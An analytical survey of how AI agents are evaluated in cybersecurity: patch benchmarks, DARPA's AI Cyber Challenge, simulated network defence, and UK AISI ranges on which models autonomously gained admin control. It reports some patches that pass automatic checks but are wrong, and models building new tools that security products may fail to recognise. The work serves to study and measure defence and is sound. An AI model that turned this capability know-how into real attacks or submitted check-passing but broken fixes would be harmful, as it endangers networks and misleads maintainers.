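| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% | $13,862 |
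| Researchers' harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | $11,285 |
| Researchers' harness with o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% | $3,216 |

The 90% score is for repairing flaws that someone else had already found and explained. When o3 had to find flaws itself, it succeeded on 5 of 40 tasks. As on MHBench, the harness made a large difference. With Codex CLI's editing tools and no limit on steps, o3 repaired 36 flaws, compared with 14 in the researchers' simpler harness, which allowed 50 calls to the model.

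Pricing the tasks in dollars gives more weight to flaws that an organisation considered important, and allows a comparison with the cost of running the agent. Codex CLI with o4-mini repaired flaws worth $14,422 for an estimated $21 in model usage. That estimate leaves out the time a maintainer (a person responsible for the software) would spend reviewing the patches. The prices also reflect what organisations chose to pay, which may be very different from the damage an attack would do.

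Dollar totals are also easy to misread. The largest bounty for a fix is $7,621, more than half of any agent's total, so one task can move an agent a long way up the ranking. The paper's headline figure of $69,508 for all agents counts a repair once for every agent that made it. Counting each repair only once gives $14,793.50.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025, DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that included finding and repairing software flaws. Seven teams ran systems that had to work without human help for about 143 hours. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the scored challenges came from 24 open-source projects, including the network tool Wireshark, and contained 63 planted flaws. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand so that models could not have seen the answers in training.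 Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on model usage.

The scoring rules favoured repair. A patch earned up to six points, an exploit up to two, and a correct verdict on another tool's bug report up to one. Teams could gain or lose up to seven more points depending on how they grouped findings that belonged to the same flaw. Points for patches, exploits and verdicts fell by up to half as the deadline approached. Wrong submissions reduced a team's total for that challenge, but only by 6% when half of the submissions were wrong, so teams could take some risks.

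In the semifinal, a team needed its own exploit to earn points for a patch. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the exploits of all seven teams. This change let a team earn points for repairing a flaw it could not exploit, and made it harder for a patch to pass by blocking only one attack.

Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. The 43 patched flaws are 68% of those planted and 80% of those found, although DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and patched 25%. These are combined results, and no single system did as well.

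DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Slides by its programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* show that this is the cost per successful submission of any kind, including exploits and verdicts, not just repairs. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,350 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. One good system working alone would probably cost less per patch, since the total includes finding the flaws and a lot of duplicated work.

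The contest scores are a poor measure of which team's models were best at repair. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept running. Building Wireshark for the contest took about a terabyte of disk space, and Zhang, Park and colleagues think this may have severely disrupted two of the other leading systems.

Their most useful evidence on repair comes from a separate experiment. They gave two general-purpose patching agents a working exploit for each of the 63 flaws, and security experts then read the patches that had passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the other agent. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours along edges. Others cut off an endless loop after an arbitrary number of rounds. The top two teams in the contest did better,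 with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches for them, and the later study counted 25 and 12. By the later count, the teams patched about half of the real flaws they found, compared with 80% of the planted ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that success on planted flaws may not fully carry over to real ones.

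### Checking that behaviour is unchanged

The image patch passed because no test checked the colours. AutoPatchBench, which Meta (2025) released four months before the final, is meant to automate this kind of check. It contains 136 flaws in real C and C++ programs. Google's OSS-Fuzz service found them by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs until it crashes.

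The scorer first builds the patched program and runs the input that caused the original crash. It then fuzzes the program for another ten minutes to look for new crashes. Finally, it runs the patched program and the developers' repaired version on the same inputs. It pauses both programs after the repaired code has run and compares their internal values, such as the result of a function. A difference suggests that the patch has changed what the program does. The scorer runs each input three times so it can ignore values that vary at random.

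Meta tried this on 113 of the simpler flaws. Each model produced a patch that built and stopped the crash for about 60% of the flaws, but a patch that passed every check for only 5–11%. These percentages are a poor guide to how current agents would perform, because the models are now old and Meta's patching tool was basic and could change only one function. The drop still shows how much a benchmark with only the basic checks would have overstated these models' success, since it would have reported about 60%.

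Security experts then reviewed 44 patches that had survived the extra fuzzing and accepted 5. The automatic comparison passed all 5, but also 7 of the 39 that the experts rejected. It was therefore useful for filtering out bad patches, although most of the patches it approved were wrong. One known gap that Meta lists is that the scorer treats two versions of a program as behaving identically if both run out of time.

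### Repair results in late 2026

Agents have improved much since then, and the best now pass almost all tests that use a single exploit. *PatchBench* has 213 tasks built from old flaws in C and C++ programs. Shen and colleagues moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and altered the surrounding code, so that an agent could not reproduce a fix it remembered. The three best of 11 agents blocked the original exploit in more than 97% of tasks. They passed 75–82% of tasks when the scorer tried several related exploits, and about half when it also checked that the program handled harmless inputs as a correctly repaired version would.

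There were 67 tasks that no agent solved. The researchers had deliberately chosen flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions in the crash report, so the agents would probably do better on a more typical mix of flaws.

When developers repair a flaw, they often add tests for how the program should now work. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) used these tests as another source of evidence about behaviour in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. They collected 112 repairs with such tests from 84 projects and ran three Claude models on them.

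| Model | Known exploit blocked | Existing tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that blocked the exploit failed the developers' new tests. In the programming language PHP, for example, a function that produces a range of values crashed on certain mixtures of inputs. A patch that rejects every mixture stops the crash and passes the existing tests, but it also rejects mixtures that PHP is meant to accept. Failing a developer's test doesn't prove that the flaw remains, because the patch may be secure but break something else.

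From the oldest model to the newest, the score on developers' tests, the stricter measure, rose by 17 percentage points and the exploit score rose by 12.5, so the gap between them is narrowing, though it remains large. These figures don't support Le and colleagues' conclusion that the stricter score is improving much more slowly than the exploit score.

They also found that exploit scores depend heavily on the instructions in the agent's harness. Adding instructions for building and testing the software raised Claude Sonnet 4.0's exploit score on C and C++ programs from 72% to 92%. Its score on the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, or two more repairs out of 25.

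*CWE-bench*, published in November 2026 by the company Collinear AI, tests whether agents can find flaws as well as repair them. The agent receives the code of a real project and a description of what an attacker might try to do, but isn't told what kind of flaw the researchers planted, where it is, or how many places it affects. The 250 tasks cover 185 types of weakness in eight programming languages, and the company keeps 150 tasks private. A patch must block the exploits and preserve the program's functions. Reviewers looked for incomplete patches that passed the checks and sound patches that failed, then adjusted the checks.

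| Agent's model | Average success per attempt | Solved in at least one of four attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

The top four are too close to rank with confidence. The scores are far above the 12.5% that the best agent scored on BountyBench's Detect tasks in 2025. Not all of the rise comes from better models, because the tasks differ and agents in *CWE-bench* don't have to write an exploit. But agents can now complete most of these audits without being told where the flaw is, which the 2025 results gave little reason to expect.

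The score for four attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which patch works. The benchmark's scorer can do this because it has the exploits, but the owner of a program with an unknown flaw does not have them, so consistency matters more to that owner. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all four attempts in more tasks (138, compared with 132). Results also vary by type of flaw. The best agent repaired 79.5% of flaws in cryptography and the handling of secrets, but the best score for login and session flaws was 59.8%.

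### From test scores to repaired software

In all of these tests, the agent works on a copy that nobody is using, whereas a defender may have to keep a service online while patching it. A patch also protects nobody until maintainers accept it and users install it. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI gives some idea of how long that can take. In a critical review of the ledger, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026).

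Only about 4% of the flaws in those two groups were therefore marked as fixed. This figure doesn't measure how often AI repair succeeds, so it doesn't contradict the 67% in *CWE-bench*. Some reports may have been recent, and a maintainer has to confirm the flaw, review the change and release a new version no matter who writes the patch. The figure does show that far more flaws have been found than fixed. A model that writes patches in minutes will reduce this backlog only if maintainers can check the patches quickly, and the experts' reviews give them good reason to check.

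Machine-checked proofs could take over part of that checking. A proof can cover every input that meets its stated conditions, not just the particular inputs tried in a test, and a computer can verify each step. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs that blocked the proof. Such work had previously taken experts years, including 20 person-years for seL4, the core of an operating system.

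Proofs are useful for repair because an attacker cannot get around a proven property with a new variant of the exploit, as long as the proof's conditions hold. Those conditions can be narrow. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size and programs that do one thing at a time. A proof also covers only the property it states. If the agent that patched mruby had added its check everywhere the virtual machine reads arguments, the patched program might have been proven memory-safe even though the compiler still produced wrong instructions.

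## Testing defence of a network during an attack

An agent defending a live network has less freedom than one repairing a copy of a program. The intruder keeps moving while the defender decides what to do, and shutting down a machine interrupts the people who depend on it. Tests of live defence therefore count both the attacker's damage and the disruption the defender causes. The weight given to each can determine whether a defender appears better than no defender.

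### The loop and the score

In each step of a live-defence test, the attacker makes a move, such as scanning for other machines or breaking into one. The defender sees alerts, but some of the attacker's moves raise none, and ordinary users set off false ones. The defender then chooses a response, and the test adds up the penalties for that step.

Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) describe a simple version of this kind of test in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. In their competition, CAGE Challenge 2, software defends a factory's simulated network of 13 machines, divided into three sections, or subnets. The attacker starts with full control of one user's machine, and the defender cannot remove it from there. The attacker then tries to reach and disrupt the server that keeps the factory running.

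The defender can monitor the whole network, analyse one machine, or place a decoy, which is a fake service that wastes the attacker's time. It can also remove the intruder from a machine, but only before the intruder gains full control of it. Restoring the machine to a clean state works even after that, but the defender loses a point each time.

The score adds up two kinds of cost over all the steps:

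Total cost = Σₜ (loss from compromise in step t + cost of responses in step t)

In each step of CAGE Challenge 2, the defender loses 0.1 points for every additional ordinary machine that the attacker fully controls, 1 point for every server, and 10 points if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The organisers publish the total loss as a negative number, so the best possible score is 0.

In this invented example, an attack lasts ten steps. Without a defender, the attacker takes over a second user machine in step 3, a server in step 6 and the operational server in step 9, then disrupts the operational server in step 10. In the table, restoring any machine also stops the attack from spreading further.

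| Defender | Loss from compromise | Cost of responses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 17.8 | 0 | 17.8 |
| Restores the user machine in step 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Restores the first server in step 7 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Restores a machine in every step and keeps the attacker out | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The early response is best here only because the attack would otherwise have spread. If the attacker had stopped at the second user machine, a defender would have lost 0.8 points by leaving that machine alone and 1.1 by restoring it. The defender in the last row would lose its 10 points even if nobody attacked. To score well, a defender has to judge which alerts are real and what the attacker will do next.

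### CybORG and the CAGE Challenges

The CAGE Challenges run on CybORG, an open-source simulator. They gave researchers a shared network, the same attackers and one scoring rule, so that they could compare defenders directly. Most entries to Challenge 2 were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which the defender plays through many simulated attacks and gradually learns to favour actions that lead to better scores. Unlike a language model, such a defender learns only from the simulator.

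The organisers tested the entries against three scripted attackers, running 1,000 simulated attacks for each combination of attacker and attack length. B-line is given the network layout in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander has to explore, and tries to control every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, so it shows which defenders respond when there is no attack.

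The trained defenders did well by this measure. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) reproduces baselines in which a defender that did nothing for 100 steps lost 1,134 points against B-line and 972 against Meander. The best entries lost about 11 against B-line and 17 against Meander. No entry was best against both attackers, but almost all scored a perfect 0 against Sleep.

### Attackers the defender has not met

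A scripted attacker is predictable, so a defender can learn its patterns rather than how to defend a network. Kiely and colleagues write that a single defender trained against one attacker does badly against others, while one trained against all of them does worse against each than a defender trained only against that attacker. In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) ran one defender for 10,000 steps against each attacker. The Meander attacker had full control of a machine in 82 steps, and the B-line attacker in 903.

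Wolk and colleagues, a team at Apple whose best entry came second in the challenge, tested six trained defenders against an attacker they had not seen, a version of Meander changed so that it could attack machines it had already broken into. This made it less efficient, because it wasted moves on machines it still controlled, and the penalty for doing nothing fell from 972 to 794. Even so, five of the six defenders did worse than they had against the original Meander, by 11% to 65%. The new attacker also returned to machines after the defender had evicted it, which the defenders had never experienced in training. They still did far better than the untrained baselines, so their training helped, but it had partly fitted them to Meander's behaviour.

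Small changes to the network did more harm. When the researchers swapped the names and software of four user machines, their best entry's total penalty across all the challenge's attacks rose from 57 to 166. The simulator describes the network as a string of bits in which each machine has a fixed position, so a defender can learn which decoy works at each position. That knowledge becomes wrong when a different machine appears there. Giving the attacker extra routes between machines, which the researchers consider a more realistic difference, raised the same entry's penalty by only about 25%.

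CAGE Challenge 4 has a larger network, several defenders working as a team, and attacks lasting 500 steps. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) tested the challenge's two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. They reproduced both published scores, then changed the scripted attacker so that it gained full control faster, returned more often to machines it held and spent more of its time doing damage. KEEP's penalty rose from 187 to 1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from 136 to 843. *Trident* (2026) also reports much worse results for published defenders against automatically generated attack strategies. However, a more destructive attacker would increase any defender's penalty, so the Apple test is clearer evidence that trained defenders adapt too closely to the attackers they practise against.

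The choice of attacker can even reverse a conclusion. In *No One Architecture Fits All*, Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared attackers trained by reinforcement learning with attackers based on language models. In CAGE Challenge 4, the best reinforcement-learning attacker disrupted at least one machine in 78.5% of runs, and the best language model did so in 18%. On a simulated network of 1,010 machines, the reinforcement-learning attackers never succeeded, so testing with them alone would have given the defender a perfect record, but the best language model succeeded in 55% of runs.

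### What goes into a CAGE score

A defender's total score does not show why it lost points. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator in Challenge 4 deducts a point for every restoration, although the reward tables in its documentation do not list this deduction. These deductions account for 41% of the points KEEP lost and about 40 of the 51 points by which it trailed H-MARL Expert. Most of H-MARL Expert's lead therefore comes from ordering fewer restorations. It may have ordered fewer because it defended better, since a defender that stops an intruder early has less to restore, but nobody could tell from the published scores.

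The simulator also ignores any order that arrives while a defender is still carrying out an earlier one, but it still penalises the defender if the ignored order was to restore. Both reference defenders check whether they are busy first. When the researchers switched off KEEP's check, its total penalty rose by about 100 points, almost entirely because of restorations that never took place.

Close rankings are also unreliable. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and the official evaluation script does not keep those choices the same between runs, so the same defender's scores on the same 100 simulated attacks can differ by up to 15 points. First and second place on the challenge's leaderboard are less than 5 points apart. *CybORG++* (2024) also describes several bugs in Challenge 2, including one that made the simulator treat one type of decoy as another, and concludes that they probably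 influenced the defenders' strategies.

### From a simulator to a cyber range

Real networks produce messier alerts than simulators do. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (September 2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained defenders in a simulator, then tested how well that training carried over to defending ADS-24, a network of 37 Windows and Linux virtual machines on a Swedish cyber range.

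An automated tool called Lore attacks the network for two hours. Every 30 seconds, the harness checks for new alerts and passes them to the defender in simplified form. The defender can shut a machine down or block its traffic to other subnets. It cannot undo either action, so the harm from a mistake early in the attack keeps growing until the end.

An outside party rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For each step that the attacker controls a machine, the defender loses points equal to the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings. The defender loses points equal to the availability rating for each step that a machine is shut down, and half as many if its traffic is only blocked. For the payroll server, the penalty per step is 7 points for an intruder and 5 for a shutdown. For the file server, the penalty is 4 points in either case,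 so shutting it down improves the score only if doing so stops the attack from spreading.

The researchers trained two versions of a defender called Vejde on 2 million simulated steps, with varying attackers, starting points and networks. One version learned from reliable alerts, and the other learned with 1% rates of false and missed alerts. The researchers compared both with a simple rule that acts on every alert and with a defender that does nothing.

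The researchers also varied the test conditions over 134 runs. Under its "Guided" policy, Lore ignores machines that are not on the fastest path to the payroll server. Under its "Exploratory" policy, it chooses targets more randomly and has more types of action available. Some runs had simulated users who sent emails and opened files, which roughly doubled the rate of false alerts. The researchers also randomly removed machines from a set of three. The table gives the average total cost, so lower is better.

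| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Acts on every alert | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Vejde, reliable alerts in training | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Vejde, unreliable alerts in training | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | not tested | 2,956 | not tested | 2,875 |

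Doing nothing worked better than every automated defender against the Guided attacker. Only the Vejde version trained with unreliable alerts did better than doing nothing against the Exploratory attacker. The defenders limited the attack, but the disruption they caused outweighed the damage they prevented. For example, with users present, the Vejde version trained with reliable alerts cut the Guided attacker's damage from 2,883 to 1,435 points but added 11,770 points of disruption.

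Nyberg and colleagues conclude that their trained defenders were more efficient overall than the simple rule, but their results support this only for the version trained with unreliable alerts. The other version did worse than the rule in all four conditions. Adding errors to the training cut Vejde's cost by 37% to 56%, which is good evidence that a simulator should include the mistakes of real monitoring. Removing machines had no significant effect. Vejde represents machines by type and connections instead of fixed position, which should help it cope with such changes, but this was a mild test because the removed machines were not on the Guided attacker's path.

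The results also depend on how the score weighs damage against disruption. With users present, damage from the Guided attacker would have to count about 3.4 times as much, relative to disruption, before the better Vejde version matched doing nothing. That weighting might be reasonable for an organisation that would lose far more from stolen data than from a few hours of downtime.

Running the test without an active defender also exposed a fault in the experiment. For several rounds, Lore had not been working properly, and the researchers thought its poor results meant the defenders were blocking it. They noticed the problem only when Lore still did badly in these runs. After that, they began each day with an undefended run to check that the attacks worked.

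### What five people can show

Five people with experience in log analysis did the same task with simulated users present. The two who faced the Exploratory attacker had costs of 2,617 and 3,133, far below the best automated defender's average of 8,597. The three who faced the Guided attacker had costs of 2,372, 2,999 and 3,497. Only the lowest of these three was better than the average for doing nothing.

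The two Exploratory results show that a much better response was possible with the same two commands. The people did better because their responses lost them only about 800 to 1,100 points, compared with more than 4,000 for the most cautious automated defender, which suggests that the automated defenders responded too heavily. The people were not much better at limiting the attacker's damage, and against the Guided attacker they allowed more of it than any automated defender did.

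The test included too few people to show how well professional responders would do on average, or whether people do better against the Guided attacker than a defender that does nothing. The people also had more detailed information than the automated defenders. They could read the original alerts on a dashboard, while the automated defenders received them sorted into a limited set of attack signs. Some of the human advantage may have come from that extra detail, in which case it would shrink if the software could use the detail too.

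### Language models on both sides

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) introduced language models as defenders in CAGE Challenge 4. Shaikh and colleagues note that teams made up only of language models performed much worse than trained defenders in that challenge. But language models can work directly on real software, where they are not limited to a short list of actions.

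The security company Alias Robotics and its academic partners ran 23 attack-and-defence capture-the-flag (CTF) matches between teams of AI agents (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, *Cybersecurity AI*, 2025). The two teams in each match had identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had one agent to attack and one to defend, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrative access to its team's machine, while the attacking agent received only the address of its target. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and teams earned points for capturing flags and for keeping their own services running.

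The 46 team results look very different depending on what counts as success.

| Definition of success | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: gained access to the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attack: captured the first flag | 6 | 13.0% |
| Attack: captured the flag that requires full control | 1 | 2.2% |
| Defence: repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: also kept every service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
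| Defence: also suffered no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

By the loosest definitions of success, defence worked about twice as often as attack, a statistically significant difference. The advantage disappears when the defender also has to keep its services running. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost points when a service stopped working. In the 11 matches that had a winner, the researchers attribute only 3 wins to captured flags, so the other 8 depended mainly on which team kept its services running better.

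Balassone and colleagues tighten the definition of defence but keep the loosest definition of attack. If a successful attack meant capturing the first flag, attacks would succeed about as often as defence does under its strictest definition. If it meant gaining full control, defence would again be well ahead. No single definition is right for every purpose. An intruder may need only basic access to get one readable file, but full control of many machines to shut down a company. The owner of a web shop would hardly count a repair as a success if it took the shop offline.

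The strictest measure of defence also depends on the opponent. A team could meet it because its repair kept the intruder out or because the attacking agent never found a way in, so the same defending agents would probably score below 15.2% against better attackers.

The researchers describe attack and defence as about equally successful under the stricter definitions of defence, but there are too few data to establish that. Compared with the strictest form of defence, attack could plausibly be anywhere from 4 percentage points less successful to 30 points more successful. The 46 results are also not fully independent, because both teams in a match had the same machine. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams repaired a flaw or neither did. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. In addition, Alias Robotics develops the harness that the researchers urge defenders to adopt. The study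 does show that a claim about whether AI favours attackers or defenders means little until someone specifies what each side has to achieve.

### Longer exercises with defending agents

The same company and its partners later ran longer contests on larger networks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI attacker on networks where nobody responded, then added defending agents that secured machines and watched for intrusions during the attack. On two MHBench networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the most effective defence. Across all the scenarios, its success fell from 41–100% to 0–55%.

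A defender can detect an intruder quickly and still fail to stop the attack. In a simulated company network, the researchers' own small model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it did not replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out of the systems it was defending. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took 45% fewer machines and progressed about three times more slowly.

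These figures count captured flags and compromised machines, so they do not penalise a defender for disrupting legitimate work. The ADS-24 results show that this omission can matter. In all four conditions, the Vejde version trained with reliable alerts allowed the least damage of any automated defender but also had the highest total cost.

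## Using AI attackers to measure how well a network is defended

An organisation may care less about the skill of one defending agent than about whether its whole network would stop an intruder. To find out, it can have a testing agent attack the network and see how far the agent gets. Companies have long hired human red teams for this, but a human team usually attacks once, in its own way, and writes a report. A testing agent's results can be treated as a measurement because the evaluator can run the agent a dozen times from the same position, change one thing about the network, and run it a dozen times more.

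### Turning an attack into a measurement

The evaluator gives the agent a goal, such as taking control of the machines that hold a company's research, and a starting position. An agent that starts outside, with no account, has to get through the whole defence. One that starts with control of an ordinary machine tests only the inner defences, on the assumption that some intruder will eventually get that far. The evaluator also limits the agent's time or spending, because it could otherwise keep trying indefinitely.

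The simplest result to record is whether the agent reached its goal, but a defender wants to know much more than that. The length of an attack shows how long a security team would have had to notice it, the cost shows how cheaply an attacker could repeat it elsewhere, and alerts show whether the team would have had any warning. An attack that succeeds after setting off twenty alarms on the first day points to a different problem from one that succeeds without setting off any.

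Evaluators can also record how far a failed attack got. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from the US defence contractor Booz Allen, divides an attack into seven stages: scanning the target, getting in, securing a lasting foothold, obtaining passwords, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines and reaching the objective. If every attack fails, but most fail only when trying to move to other machines, the network is in more danger than the number of successful attacks suggests.

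All these numbers depend on the attacker as well as the network. Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the attack. A cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models (Constantin, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, 2026). Booz Allen sells cyber-defence services and uses the results to call for faster investment in them, but its point about harnesses agrees with the MHBench results.

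### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used to adapt public capture-the-flag challenges for its tests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI began building its own cyber ranges partly because those challenges were too simple and poorly represented defensive monitoring. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

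That version of the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer version was better. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance more than a third of the time.

AISI deliberately left a weak route through the range The Last Ones for models to find. This helps when measuring attackers, because the task is guaranteed to have a solution and any failure is due to the agent. But it makes the range almost useless for measuring a defence, because a successful attack may only show that the agent found the planted weakness.

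AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, had no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, describes it as the institute's hardest range to date. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The designers used threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and how.

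*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the defences in more detail. The network has three separate parts, for corporate work, management and research. It has a single sign-on system, a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines. The agent started on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no account. It was told only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

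AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both successful models cost between $10 and $11 an hour (median cost divided by median time), so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper almost entirely because it finished sooner.

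Headlines focused on the fastest successful run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median run took nearly three times as long. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. The comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

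AISI found it striking that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done in the institute's earlier ranges. Many security products work by recognising known tools and methods, so an attacker that makes new ones during the attack is harder to recognise.

### What twelve successes in twelve runs can show

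An attack that sometimes fails can still get a perfect score in a small number of attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were 90%, it would have a 28% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). At a rate of 80%, the chance would be about 7%, and at just under 74% it would be 2.5%. The usual 95% interval excludes rates that would give twelve straight successes less than a 2.5% chance, so it runs from roughly 74% to 100%.

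The interval for GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs starts slightly lower, at about 72%. Leaving out the interrupted run is reasonable because the fault was unrelated to the attack. If AISI had counted that run as a failure, the interval would have started at about 62%.

Whether an attack succeeds 75% or 100% of the time hardly matters to the owner of such a network. The width of the interval matters much more when someone wants to know whether a new control has helped, because a fall from 100% to 80% could easily go unnoticed in a dozen runs.

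The interval also accounts only for chance variation between repeated runs of the same attack on the same network. All twelve runs faced the same configuration, including any mistakes in it. Another hundred runs would narrow the interval but would not show how well another company's network is defended.

### How the test conditions affect the result

One of those mistakes, an error in the range's router, gave the models a large advantage by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but AISI treats the test as one of assumed compromise, as if an intruder already had a foothold inside the network. The result therefore mainly reflects Zero Energy's inner defences. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

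The second major limit is that no people or AI agents responded to the attack. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but there was no SOC. As Thesis9 notes, the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. Even the fastest run would have given an alert team more than five hours to act. Defending agents held the attacker back considerably in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, so a team that noticed and responded to the attack could plausibly have made a large difference here too.

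The network also lacked some protection that a well-run company might have. AISI had switched off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects stored login secrets, because they worked badly inside the simulated machines. The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Many real networks are no more up to date, but the result does not show how well a fully updated network would have resisted the attack.

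AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access. Disabling the safeguards is still the right choice for measuring a defence. If a model refuses to attack, the network's defences go untested, and an evaluator who counted the refusal as a failed attack would overestimate them.

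The effect of the range's simplicity is harder to judge. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems, real users or neglected old software. A real company would offer more ways in, because users can be deceived and old systems often have known flaws, but an attacker would also have many more machines to search. AISI says a network without any cloud services is unusual today. A company that manages its logins through a cloud provider cannot use this test to estimate its own risk.

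AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities, because a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate cannot rise any further, but its time and cost could still fall.

A network that withstands every attack by one AI model may be vulnerable to another within months. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but by mid-November another model was succeeding every time. AISI adds that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. When evaluators report that a network withstood an attack, they therefore need to name the attacker, its budget and the date of the test, and to repeat the test when stronger models appear.

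AISI's main purpose was to measure the models. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presents the range as a test of whether a model can find and use an attack path on its own. The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. Under OpenAI's definition, one way a model can reach that level is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

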